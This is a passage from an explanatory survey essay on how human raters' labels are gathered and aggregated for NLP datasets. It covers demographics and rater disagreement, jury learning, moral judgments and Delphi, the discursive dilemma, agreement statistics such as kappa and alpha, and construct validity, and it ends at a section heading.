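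For raters who also appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions and ID numbers improved them much more. For new raters, demographics made almost no difference. Nearly all the improvement from demographics was for raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, rather than those who shared a common one. The model had apparently used the unique combinations to identify individual raters and learned how each of them labels texts.

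Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, seem to have found the opposite. They predicted offensiveness ratings from 0 to 4, using the same collection of toxicity ratings as the 2023 study by Orlikowski's team. With the text alone, the model was off by an average of 0.88 points. Adding the raters' demographics reduced the error to 0.79, and adding their answers to a survey about online experiences as well reduced it to 0.69. The raters' ID numbers made the predictions slightly worse.

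Part of this improvement may have come from identifying individual raters. Fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one rater, so the full description nearly always identified one person, and in words that a language model can use more easily than an arbitrary ID number. But this can't explain all of the improvement, because a model with only three facts (race, use of social media, and whether the rater thinks toxic posts are a problem) also reached an error of 0.79, and so few facts would rarely single out one person among thousands. No single trait did nearly as well. Race alone gave an error of 0.88, the same as the text alone, and gender alone gave 1.0.

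These results suggest that a rater's past labels best predict their next one, that relevant opinions help somewhat, and that broad demographic categories help little. They don't show that researchers can ignore demographics when recruiting, because race can matter a great deal to how raters label a conversation about lynching even if it predicts individual labels poorly across thousands of miscellaneous comments.

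### Sampling, reweighting and separate results

If a label is meant to represent a population's views, the obvious approach is to recruit raters who resemble that population. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual pools of raters don't resemble the populations they are meant to represent. American workers on Mechanical Turk, for example, are younger and more often white than the US population. Projects also often set no limit on how many items one person can label, so a dataset may mostly reflect the judgments of a few prolific raters.

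When recruiting a matching sample is impractical, researchers can reweight the one they have, as pollsters do. Each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose half the population is over 45, and a joke offends 70% of that half and 40% of the younger half, or 55% overall. If only 20% of the raters are over 45, the unweighted figure is 46% and the majority label is "not offensive". Weighting each older rater by 2.5 and each younger rater by 0.625 brings the figure back to 55%.

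Reweighting works only if the older raters in the sample are typical of older people, and those who do online piecework may not be. It also doesn't stop a majority from outvoting a minority. If the group mocked in the earlier comment made up 4% of the raters instead of 10%, the unweighted share offended would be about 23%. Correct weights would raise it to 27%, the right figure for the population, but the majority label would still be "not offensive".

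Reporting each group's result separately avoids this. The dataset would record that the comment offended 90% of the targeted group and 20% of everyone else, and a user of the data could decide which figure matters. Getting enough raters is difficult, however. In a random sample of 80 raters, a group that makes up 10% of the population would have about eight members, and one person's answer would move the group's figure by 12.5 percentage points. Testing whether a difference between groups is significant takes even more raters. Even DICES, with its exceptionally large panel, planned for only about ten people in each combination of age and race.

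Recruiting more members of a small group can also disadvantage the group. Fleisig and Blodgett's team warn that the extra work can burden minorities if they get little in return, and that detailed personal data makes raters easier to identify.

### Predicting the people who weren't asked

Most items in a large dataset will never have ratings from everyone whose opinion matters, so some researchers train models to predict the missing ratings. Fleisig and colleagues designed their 2023 model to find comments on which the targeted group disagrees with the majority. One part of the model identifies the group a comment targets, and the other predicts how raters from that group would score it.

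Compared with a model that ignored who the raters were, the system reduced the average error in predicting the group's mean rating from 0.76 to 0.59 points, or 22%. An error of 0.59 on a five-point scale is still large enough to misclassify many borderline comments. The system can also predict ratings for the wrong group. In a check of 100 comments, it named exactly the right groups for 58 and at least partly the right ones for 81. The authors suggest using it to flag comments for human review, and warn that its predictions cannot replace recruiting members of the group.

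*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) leaves the choice of population to the person who will use the labels. That person specifies a jury, such as 12 people, half of them women and a quarter of them Black. The system has a model of every rater in the dataset. It draws raters who fit the specification, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this many times and reports the median of the averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the result.

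The jury's specified makeup can decide the label. For the comment that offends 90% of the targeted group and 20% of everyone else, on average 49% of a 12-member jury would be offended if five members came from the group, and 55% if six did. The votes can't determine whether five or six is the right number.

Gordon's team asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. Compared with the raters in a large toxicity dataset, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the choice of raters matters in practice, but not that the new labels were better. The team's model did predict individual jurors' ratings more accurately than a standard model trained on combined labels, with an average error of 0.62 points against 1.05.

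As in the studies by Orlikowski and colleagues, much of that accuracy came from using the identities of individual raters. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein cite an error of 0.81 for the jury system when it used only the text and demographics, and 0.61 when it also used each rater's identity. A jury can therefore include only people whose past labels are in the dataset. If the dataset has six non-binary raters, every non-binary juror is a model of one of those six.

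### Grouping raters by how they label

Researchers can group raters who give similar labels instead of sorting them by age or race, so they don't need raters' personal information. In the earlier example of friendly insults, this would separate the three raters who always marked the insults as offensive from the two who never did.

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, turned this into a method for training models. They measure how well each pair of raters agrees on the items both have labeled, then use a clustering algorithm to group raters who agree. Each group votes on each item, with an extra rater to break ties. They then train a model to predict every group's label, and take the majority of those predictions as the output. In a set of Nigerian Pidgin posts, for example, 11 raters formed groups of three, three and five.

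They tested the method on sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. For hate speech, a model trained on ordinary majority labels had an average F1 score of 61.2 across 13 datasets, while the best version of the new method scored 73.9. The average rose from 42.7 to 55.1 for sentiment and from 45.1 to 49.2 for emotion.

These gains look less impressive in detail. On isiZulu hate speech, the score rose from 21.0 to 89.7, which accounts for 5.3 of the 12.7 points gained in the hate speech average. A model would score roughly 21 by giving every post the same label, so the ordinary model had probably failed to learn anything. The dataset also had only three raters, all of whom labeled every post, so each rater formed a group of one and there was no clustering.

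Clustering took place in six of the 13 hate speech datasets. On those six, the ordinary model averaged 64.3, the best version of the method averaged 72.1, and the same kind of model with a separate output for each rater averaged 71.5. So most of the improvement came from training on several sets of labels, and little of it from the clusters. (Clusters helped more with another version of the model, and in large datasets they are much cheaper than modelling every rater.)

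It's also unclear whether the method represents minority views any better. Belay and colleagues scored all the models against the original majority labels, so a model would have lost points for correctly predicting an outvoted group's view. Raters can also be outvoted in the final vote between clusters, which gives a cluster of three raters the same weight as a cluster of five, for no reason connected with the population the label is supposed to represent.

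### Who does the labelling

All these remedies depend on raters reporting what they really think. The *Consensus Trap* review by Munir and colleagues gives some reasons to doubt this. They reviewed 346 papers, selected from 30,897 at seven conferences, and sorted what they read into themes.

According to the review, projects commonly select raters for speed, past accuracy and low disagreement with others, but rarely for knowledge of the community whose language they will judge. Studies in the review found that raters were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, and that men rating how safe a street looks missed risks that women perceived. Workers also increasingly check labels that a model proposes, and they tend to accept plausible ones.

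The review describes workers with insecure incomes who give the answer they think the client wants, because an unexpected one could cost them money. This would distort the labels even from a perfectly representative panel. Suppose a platform gives less work to raters who often disagree with the majority. A member of the mocked minority who expects most others not to find the comment offensive then has an incentive to mark it "not offensive". If all the offended raters reasoned this way, the recorded share of people offended would fall from 27% to zero, and the raters would appear to agree completely.

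The review can show that researchers have reported such pressure, but not how common it is. More than half of its papers (187) come from two conferences on human–computer interaction, and only 37 come from the main conference on language processing. The search terms included "invisible work" and "epistemic justice", which favour papers that are already critical of labelling practices. The claim that a rater's lived experience fundamentally shapes their labels is also too strong given the results on predicting individual labels, though those results don't rule out large effects when a text concerns the rater's own group.

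Munir and colleagues also argue that the single correct label is an illusion, that removing disagreement is a form of "epistemic erasure", and that researchers should map the diversity of human experience instead. These arguments are about what labelling should be for, and the 346 papers can't settle them. The review's description of disagreement as a "high-fidelity signal" is partly empirical, and the rater who changed 3,199 answers in four months is evidence against it as a general rule.

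## Normative features and what a vote can establish

Suppose ten raters use a codebook to judge whether an advertisement for a flat is unfair. The advertisement says Roma tenants need not apply, and eight of the ten raters call it fair. A critic can accept that count as accurate and still call the advertisement unfair.

A more representative panel might give the same result. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that prejudice against Roma is common in Europe and that in some areas most people share it. In those areas, even a panel that perfectly matched the local population would call the advertisement fair.

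To infer "it is fair" from "most raters judge it fair", a researcher needs a further premise, such as "whatever most of these raters judge fair is probably fair". The votes can't support this premise, because it is about how reliable the votes are. The same is true of "harmful" and every other normative feature.

### Four ways to read a moral vote

A vote may be evidence of a moral fact that doesn't depend on the vote. For Condorcet's jury theorem and its successors, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the correct answer only has to exist independently of who votes and how. It could even be a standard that the society constructed before the vote. If such answers exist and people recognise them more often than not, a large majority is better evidence than one person's opinion. That is plausible for easy questions, such as whether it is wrong to help a friend spread fake news.

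It is hard to show that raters are usually right about a normative question. A researcher can check raters' answers about bills against the legislature's records, but an answer key for fairness would consist of more moral judgments. If most raters grew up with the same prejudice, they will tend to make the same mistake, and adding raters will make the majority more likely to repeat it. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that one age's universal belief can become "so palpable an absurdity" to the next, and give the defence of slavery as an example.

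They go further and call it a category error to treat morality like the weight of an ox, which a crowd at a fair once guessed very accurately on average. They argue that anyone can verify an ox's weight, while moral questions have no single verifiable answer. But an answer can exist without being verifiable, and their own example of prejudice against Roma is easier to understand if there is something for the majority to be wrong about. The narrower objection, that nobody can use a moral majority to show its own competence, is more convincing.

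A vote can also be a fair way to decide what to do when people disagree. Members of an online forum have to live under one rule about insults, and giving each of them an equal vote treats them as equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related argument by the philosopher David Estlund. He grants that some people may be better judges than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so anyone denied a vote could rightly object to being ruled by those who have one.

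This argument works even if there are no moral facts, but for the same reason it can't show that the forum's decision is morally right. It supports the forum's right to remove a post without showing that the post is harmful. It also requires voters who will live under the result. Crowd workers who label advertisements rarely will, and they may not know that they are helping to set a rule. Talat and colleagues call a moral system built on such judgments "populism without democracy", because it appeals to a majority without letting anyone take part or argue back.

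For some norms, shared attitudes make the judgment true. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) mentions that people in India consider it offensive to eat with the left hand. If nearly everyone there stopped minding, it would stop being rude. So for etiquette, "most people here treat this as rude" comes close to "this is rude here". But raters normally report a convention rather than create it, so if ten Americans all said that eating with the left hand is normal in India, they would be wrong.

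When applied to fairness, this account leaves no room for a resident who knows the local customs and objects to them. If local attitudes made the advertisement fair, a resident who called it unfair would be mistaken about those customs. Jiang and colleagues cite arguments from moral psychology that no coherent line separates moral norms from conventional ones. Even if that is right, the resident's objection makes sense, and counting local opinions doesn't show whether it is correct.

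Finally, a vote may show only whether raters consistently applied a rule that somebody adopted for other reasons. Suppose the website that carries the advertisement bans any listing that excludes tenants by ethnicity. Then eight of the ten raters made a mistake, which anyone can verify by comparing the advertisement with the rule. The justification for the rule comes from elsewhere, perhaps the law or public debate. This is the easiest of the four readings to defend because it is the narrowest claim. If the website's rule allowed such listings, a unanimous vote for "allowed" would be correct, but the advertisement could still be unfair.

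### Asking about the facts or about the rule

A researcher with a written rule might try to keep moral judgment out of the labelling. If a forum bans threats, raters could say whether each comment is threatening, and a program could then label the threatening ones as violations. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this produces the same labels as asking raters directly whether a comment breaks the rule.

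They wrote four rules, each banning anything with at least one of three features. A forum comment broke its rule if it was negative about a characteristic such as race or religion, threatened somebody, or used obscene language. The other rules applied to photographs of clothes, school meals and dogs. A dog, for example, was unsuitable for an apartment building if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each rule, the team picked 2,000 items that arguably had at least one of the features.

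One group of crowd workers said whether each of the three features was present without seeing the rule, and the researchers recorded a violation if a worker said yes to any of them. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty workers from each group labeled every item, and nobody was in both groups for the same rule. In total, 3,373 people took part.

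The rule depended only on those three features, so the two methods should have given the same result, but the labels from workers who never saw the rule yielded more violations. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothes and comments. The two groups' labels differed significantly for 38% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals with at least 20% disagreement within the first group.

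The evidence is weaker for text. Only 3.5% of comments had significantly different labels, and a test at the 5% level could flag that many by chance. But with 20 workers in each group, the test could detect only large differences on a single comment. The average difference across all 2,000 comments was too consistent to be due to chance.

Some of the gap could arise because checking several features gives workers more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a worker wrongly sees each absent feature 5% of the time. With three features to check, the worker will report at least one in 14% of acceptable comments, while a single question about the rule gives only one chance for error. But this can't easily explain why workers who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. They marked the features after giving their verdict, so they may have wanted the two to match. In a check on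 part of the data, however, asking about the features first made no significant difference to the verdicts.

Missing context doesn't explain the gap either. Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group what the judgments were about, such as whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", but didn't tell them the rule itself. This group's labels still differed from those of the workers who judged violations.

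Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people judging whether a rule was violated give the benefit of the doubt, because a wrong accusation could hurt somebody. Suppose a worker is 60% sure that a dog counts as large. If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, the worker should say yes. If a false accusation is twice as bad, the worker should say yes only when more than two-thirds sure, so the answer changes to no. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but didn't test it directly.

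The team then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels. They tested the classifiers on new items, using the verdicts of workers who knew the rule as the correct answers. Classifiers trained on the feature labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Using the feature labels lowered accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% noise to the training labels, or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching to the direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, versus 2.1% from switching to a larger model, though the results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

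This test assumes that the direct verdicts are the right target. If a forum's owner wants every obscene comment removed, the workers who gave the benefit of the doubt were too lenient, and the feature labels may be closer to what the owner wants. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should settle the facts before the verdict or the other way round. They conclude more firmly that dataset makers should disclose the exact question they asked. In their terms, even the raters with detailed guidelines in the hate speech experiment by Röttger's team were answering a factual question, since they judged whether a post met certain criteria and not whether it broke a platform's policy.

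### Delphi and its critics

The workers who judged violations in that study had a written rule to apply. Most of the judgments behind Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, came from people using their own moral intuitions. Anyone could type in a situation and get a moral verdict, such as "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child and "it's okay" for killing one to save a child.

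Delphi's developers trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) explains that they took crowd workers' judgments unchanged from existing datasets. They also generated variations automatically, so the collection contains fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgments. For example, from "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", they made the statement that doing so is rude and paired it with the answer "no, it is kind".

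Jiang and colleagues, who include Delphi's original developers, report that it matched crowd workers' judgments on 92.8% of examples it hadn't seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Three workers judged whether each of 1,000 Delphi answers was plausible, and the majority decided the grade. So crowd workers supplied both the training data and the grades. The score is good evidence that Delphi could predict what such workers, who were mostly educated white Americans, would say.

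Delphi's agreement with raters is weaker evidence that it had learned any principle behind their judgments. The Japan Times (2021) reported a test by the psychologist Joseph Austerweil, in which Delphi approved of killing one person to save 100 others but not to save 101. A panel of raters seems very unlikely to vote that way. A model can predict most individual verdicts correctly and still produce verdicts that are hard to defend together.

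Talat and colleagues object to the Delphi project as a whole as well as to its mistakes. The developers had called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe is right or wrong. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that answers "it's wrong" about a new situation makes a claim about what ought to be the case. A survey of moral opinion can include contradictory answers, but a system that gives a single verdict can't, so the diversity of opinion that the developers considered a strength becomes a problem. When the system gives the typical opinion as its verdict, it presents the average view as the correct one.

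They also argue that moral views improve through debate, as views on slavery did, and that nobody can debate with Delphi or hold it responsible. Some of Delphi's verdicts aren't about morality. For example, it called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is unwise but hardly immoral.

The objection to Delphi's verdicts depends on their wording. The developers could have built the same model to output "Most American crowd workers would call this wrong," which is a descriptive claim. Users would then learn something true about those workers from the number who agree, without having it presented as a moral conclusion. Talat and colleagues would still object to putting such a system in charge of decisions.

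Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi as a study of people's judgments. They say that releasing the judgments doesn't mean endorsing them, and that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. They trace their method to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for common patterns in people's judgments about many cases. They argue that starting from many people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own values than starting from principles the researchers picked, but they accept that crowds share prejudices. Rawls later argued that ethical theory must "work from both ends", with principles correcting judgments as well as judgments correcting principles. Jiang and colleagues agree, and say that Delphi works only from the judgments.

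To test Delphi for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, and 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. They counted every rejection as bias, which required a standard from outside the crowd. By relying on such a standard, they conceded much of what Talat and colleagues say about majorities.

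Some of those rejections may not be moral errors, because saying that homeless people "have" a right could be a claim about how the world treats them. When the team changed "have" to "should have", Delphi rejected only 0.2% of the statements.

The team then tried two corrections. First, they collected new crowd judgments on 78,131 questions from Delphi's public website, many about race, gender and other identities, and added these to the training data. That cut the rejections from 1.3% to 0.7%. The new labels still came from a crowd, but the researchers had chosen the questions to correct a prejudice. The second correction combined Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It improved results on morally charged trick questions by 3.7% and lowered agreement with the Norm Bank by 2%. Some disagreement is expected when rules sometimes override the crowd's judgment,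 so the drop isn't necessarily a fault.

A system that learns only from people's judgments has to "get lucky with ethical inputs", as Olson puts it in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*. Researchers also rely on those judgments being right when they evaluate models. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models, and found that the evaluations mostly test whether a model matches human judgments on selected scenarios.

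### Voting on the parts or on the verdict

A definition in the codebook seems to offer a way out, because raters can then vote on its parts instead of on a vague word. Suppose a codebook says that a chatbot's reply is harmful if it contains dangerous information and the reader is likely to act on it. Both conditions must hold. A user who has been quarrelling with a neighbour asks how to disable a car's brakes, and the chatbot gives a general description. Three raters judge the reply:

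| Rater | Dangerous information? | Reader likely to act on it? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | yes | yes | yes |
| Eli | yes | no | no |
| Fay | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Eli thinks the user is only venting, and Fay thinks the description is too vague to be dangerous. Each rater has applied the definition correctly to their own answers. But by majority vote, the information is dangerous, the reader is likely to act on it, and the reply isn't harmful. Together, these results contradict the codebook. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

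The researcher has to choose between taking a vote on each condition and taking a vote on the verdict. If the raters vote on each condition and the researcher then applies the definition, the reply counts as harmful, although two of the three raters think it isn't. If they vote on the verdict, it counts as not harmful, although no reason for that verdict has majority support. The two raters who voted "not harmful" disagree about both conditions. If the researcher keeps all three majority labels, a model trained on them will learn from an example that contradicts the codebook's definition.

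If each condition has a correct answer, one can compare the accuracy of the two methods. Suppose each of the three raters is right about each condition 70% of the time, all errors are independent, and each rater works out a verdict from their own answers.

| What is true of the reply | Voting on the parts gives the right verdict | Voting on the verdict gives the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 61% | 49% |
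| Only one condition holds | 83% | 89% |
| Neither condition holds | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the parts catches more harmful replies than voting on the verdict, but raises more false alarms. Adding raters makes the difference in detection much larger. To recognise a harmful reply, a rater has to be right about both conditions, and this happens 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). With 51 raters, a vote on the verdict would therefore recognise a harmful reply about 44% of the time, while voting on the parts would almost always do so.

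Those figures depend on what the raters are good at judging. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that voting on the parts tends to be more accurate when people are good at judging the parts, and voting on the verdict when they are good at judging the verdict. Voting on the parts also lets different people judge each part. A mechanic could say whether the instructions would work, and someone who has moderated similar conversations could say how often such users follow through.

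Voting on the parts does badly when any one condition is enough. Under the forum rule in the study by Balagopalan and colleagues, suppose one rater finds a comment obscene, another finds it threatening, and a third finds it insulting to a religion, while none of them sees the other two features. All three conclude that the comment breaks the rule. But each feature has only one vote out of three, so voting on the parts would clear a comment that every rater would remove. (Balagopalan and colleagues avoided this by applying the rule to each worker's answers separately.)

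Raters may also judge the parts differently under the two methods. The workers who never saw the rule reported nearly every feature more often than those who did. A researcher who switches from asking for verdicts to asking about parts may therefore change the raters' answers as well as how they are counted.

Voting on the parts makes most sense when somebody will have to justify the decision. If a platform removes a reply, it can tell the user which conditions the reply met, and the user can dispute either one. Voting on the verdict makes more sense when the definition is only a rough guide and the raters' overall judgment is more trustworthy. Courts often take this approach. Balagopalan and colleagues note that juries usually give a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact, and that US Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome before one of them writes the reasons. A researcher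 who stores each rater's answers to all three questions can apply both methods and report how often their results differ.

Neither method shows that the definition is right. The codebook reduces "harmful" to two mostly factual questions, and whoever wrote it made the moral decision that only those two things matter. A reply that humiliates a user without giving any dangerous information isn't harmful under this definition, however the raters vote.

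### What can replace a single verdict

One alternative is to publish that decision as a policy and have the label refer to it. The label "unfair" would then become "breaks the rule against excluding tenants by ethnicity". In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig and colleagues argue that when a majority vote implicitly sets the boundary of what is acceptable, the boundary is hard to locate and even harder to challenge. A Roma tenant who learns that eight of ten raters called the advertisement fair has little basis for a challenge. If the website had a written rule that allowed such advertisements, the tenant could challenge the rule.

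Somebody still has to write the policy. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" to "expert-driven" labelling: everyone in a community should have a say in its norms, while medical questions need people with medical training. They don't offer a formula for choosing a point on it, and probably nobody could. They advise making the choice openly, since a majority vote with equal weights is also a choice.

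Raters can also discuss an item before they vote. Suppose Eli is a mechanic and knows that the chatbot's description is enough to disable the brakes, while Fay has moderated a forum where users carried out similar threats. After they share this, both may call the reply harmful, and the contradiction disappears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, discussion helps most when people start with different information and perspectives. It usually improves judgments, but it can also spread misleading evidence or let one confident person lead the others to a wrong judgment.

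A researcher can check for such a person's influence by giving the same item to several panels that never meet. Even if the panels all agree, their verdict could reflect a shared prejudice, so the researcher should publish the reasons along with the verdict. Others can then object to those reasons, as Talat and colleagues think ethical debate requires.

Where people accept different standards, a dataset can report several results for the same item. The record for the advertisement might state that the website's policy allows it, that the country's discrimination law forbids it, and that 20% of local readers but 95% of Roma readers call it unfair. All of these can be true at once, and each needs its own evidence. Moral theories can also serve as standards. Talat and colleagues describe the ETHICS dataset, in which each scenario is labelled under one of five named approaches, such as utilitarianism.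 Labelling each scenario under several approaches would show where they conflict.

The website still has to publish the advertisement or reject it. When the results are shown side by side, whoever decides has to say which standard they are following, and can't present the decision as the raters'.

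## Rater agreement and construct validity

Researchers who defend a set of labels usually start by reporting how well the raters agreed, which is easy to calculate and needs no answer key. Agreement measures reliability, or whether independent raters give similar labels. Researchers need other evidence to establish construct validity, which is the extent to which the labels measure the intended concept, such as toxicity or helpfulness.

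### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items that two raters label the same way, but this is misleading when one label is common. Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 comments is acceptable:

| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: yes | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| First rater: no | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

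They agree on 92 comments. But each says yes 94% of the time, and two people answering at random in those proportions would agree on 88.7% of comments (0.94² + 0.06²). Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, gives credit only for agreement beyond that level:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or 0.29. This low value is a useful warning if the aim is to find unacceptable comments, because both raters objected to only two of the ten comments that at least one of them objected to. If each rater had said yes to half the comments and they had still disagreed on eight, kappa would have been 0.84.

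Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement between two labels drawn at random from all the labels in the dataset. The two raters above disagreed on 8% of comments. Of their 200 labels, 188 are yes and 12 are no, so two random labels would differ 11.3% of the time. Alpha is therefore also 0.29. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters, allows for missing labels, and can count some disagreements as worse than others. On a scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic", for example, a three-step disagreement can count for more than a one-step disagreement.

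Chance agreement can be defined in more than one way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which assumes that a random rater picks every option equally often, because Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha tend to fall when one label is much more common than the others. With two options, chance agreement is always 50%, so the table above would score (0.92 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.84. Both 0.84 and 0.29 are correct, because the raters agreed far more often than if they had tossed coins, but only a little more often than if they had known that most comments are acceptable and guessed without reading them.

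### Where the cut-offs came from

Many papers call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial" and one above 0.8 "almost perfect". These names come from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), which calls the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Another common rule, from Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* (1980), accepts values above 0.8 and allows tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. Carletta passed on both kappa and this rule to computational linguists. Artstein and Poesio later doubted that any single cut-off could suit every purpose.

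No kappa cut-off corresponds to a fixed level of accuracy. Suppose two raters are each right 95% of the time and make their errors independently, so that they agree on 90.5% of items. If half the items have the property being rated, kappa is 0.81, which is "almost perfect". If only 5% of the items have it, kappa is 0.45, which is "moderate", although the raters are just as accurate.

### Close agreement on the wrong thing

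Suppose raters judge 100 answers to programming questions, half of them long and half short, and every rater calls the long ones helpful and the short ones unhelpful. Their kappa is 1, and they would give the same labels again next month. Suppose 40 of the long answers and 20 of the short ones solve the user's problem. The labels are then correct for 70 of the 100 answers, even though the raters measured length. A model trained on these labels could get an unhelpful answer labeled helpful by padding it.

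*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, distinguishes random measurement errors from systematic ones. Kappa can reveal random errors, because they lower agreement, but not a systematic error that all the raters share.

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five language models score conversations for emotional support. The panel's internal consistency was 0.91 out of 1, but on a separate set of real conversations its scores had a correlation of only about 0.40 with human ratings, or 0.15 by a measure that handles tied ratings better. These low correlations don't prove that the models were measuring the wrong thing, since people also agree poorly about such conversations and most of the human ratings were bunched near the top of the scale. They do show that a panel's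 consistency can be a poor guide to how closely it will match people.

Raters can also agree because they resemble one another. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a bias in the sample of raters. In experiments in the Netherlands and the United States, the researchers asked people what position political statements expressed. People who knew more about politics were more likely to find a position in sentences that didn't explicitly state one. A team of politics students might therefore agree closely on a reading that many newspaper readers would miss.

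### When a valid measure should show disagreement

Suppose a dataset is meant to record how readers react, and every comment in it offends 60% of readers. Two randomly chosen raters who answer honestly will agree on 52% of the comments (0.6² + 0.4²). This is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero even though every label is accurate. A kappa of 0.9 would be a bad sign here, because it would suggest that the researcher had recruited only like-minded raters or used the codebook to tell them what to answer.

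The dataset can still reliably measure the share of readers offended, as it is meant to. Two separate random panels of 400 readers would nearly always put that share between 55% and 65%.

Kappa would also be zero if the raters never read the comments and said "offensive" at random 60% of the time. Having them label the comments again would separate the two cases, since random raters would repeat only 52% of their answers. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, define reliability as the stability of a measurement over time when the thing measured hasn't changed. They deliberately leave out agreement between raters, which they consider less relevant to quantitative methods. Both matter for labels made by people, because a rater with an unusual but settled view will give consistent labels over time and still disagree with other raters.

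### What construct validity means

The term "construct validity" comes from psychology. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl asked how to justify a test of something like anxiety when there is no accepted measure to check it against. They proposed spelling out how the construct should relate to other things, then checking whether the test scores fit those relations. For example, if anxiety makes people avoid certain situations, people with high scores should avoid them more often. They called the set of expected relations a nomological network. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, so researchers have to build the case for a test's validity gradually.

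In a 1989 handbook chapter called *Validity*, Messick widened the idea by applying it to the interpretation and use of a score rather than to the test itself. The same toxicity labels might be good enough to estimate how much abuse a website receives, but not to decide which accounts to close. Judging validity this way also means considering the consequences of using the score.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden reject much of this in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations may be evidence of validity but don't constitute it, and the consequences of using the test are a separate matter.

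Raters labeled the programming answers as helpful largely because of their length. Longer answers also solved more problems, so the labels had a correlation of about 0.4 with success, and someone with nothing better might reasonably use them for a rough first sort. On the causal account, the labels were never a valid measure of helpfulness, because length produced them. This account is better because it explains why the labels fail as soon as a model learns to pad its answers.

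The causal account of validity, which requires that a property exist and cause the labels, fits some constructs more easily than others. If "offensive" means that a reader took offence, the reader's reaction exists and can cause the label. For "unfair", someone would have to show that unfairness is a real property that affects what raters write down, and philosophers have long disputed that. Messick's account avoids the problem because validity depends only on whether the evidence and arguments support a particular use, but it gives no clear point at which they are sufficient.

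Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to research on AI fairness, mostly following Messick. They treat validity as a matter of degree and count the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity. One of their examples is a model that hospitals used to find the patients who most needed extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's care. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients, and only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black. A model could predict costs perfectly and still be a poor measure of need. Accuracy against a majority label has the same weakness if the label is a poor stand-in for the construct.

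Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extended the approach to evaluating generative AI. They separate four levels: the broad concept with all its meanings, the explicit definition that researchers settle on, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements. The codebook, the raters and the aggregation rule are instruments. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. A definition might list patterns such as comparing a group to animals, and people with disabilities might object that the definition leaves out calling them "inspirational". Raters could agree perfectly on every listed pattern without anyone noticing the gap.

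Wallach and colleagues also argue that testing an instrument against labeled data, as some researchers say they already do, covers only one narrow kind of validity. They add that a set of labels can be widely used without anyone having validated it.

### The toxicity labels of Civil Comments

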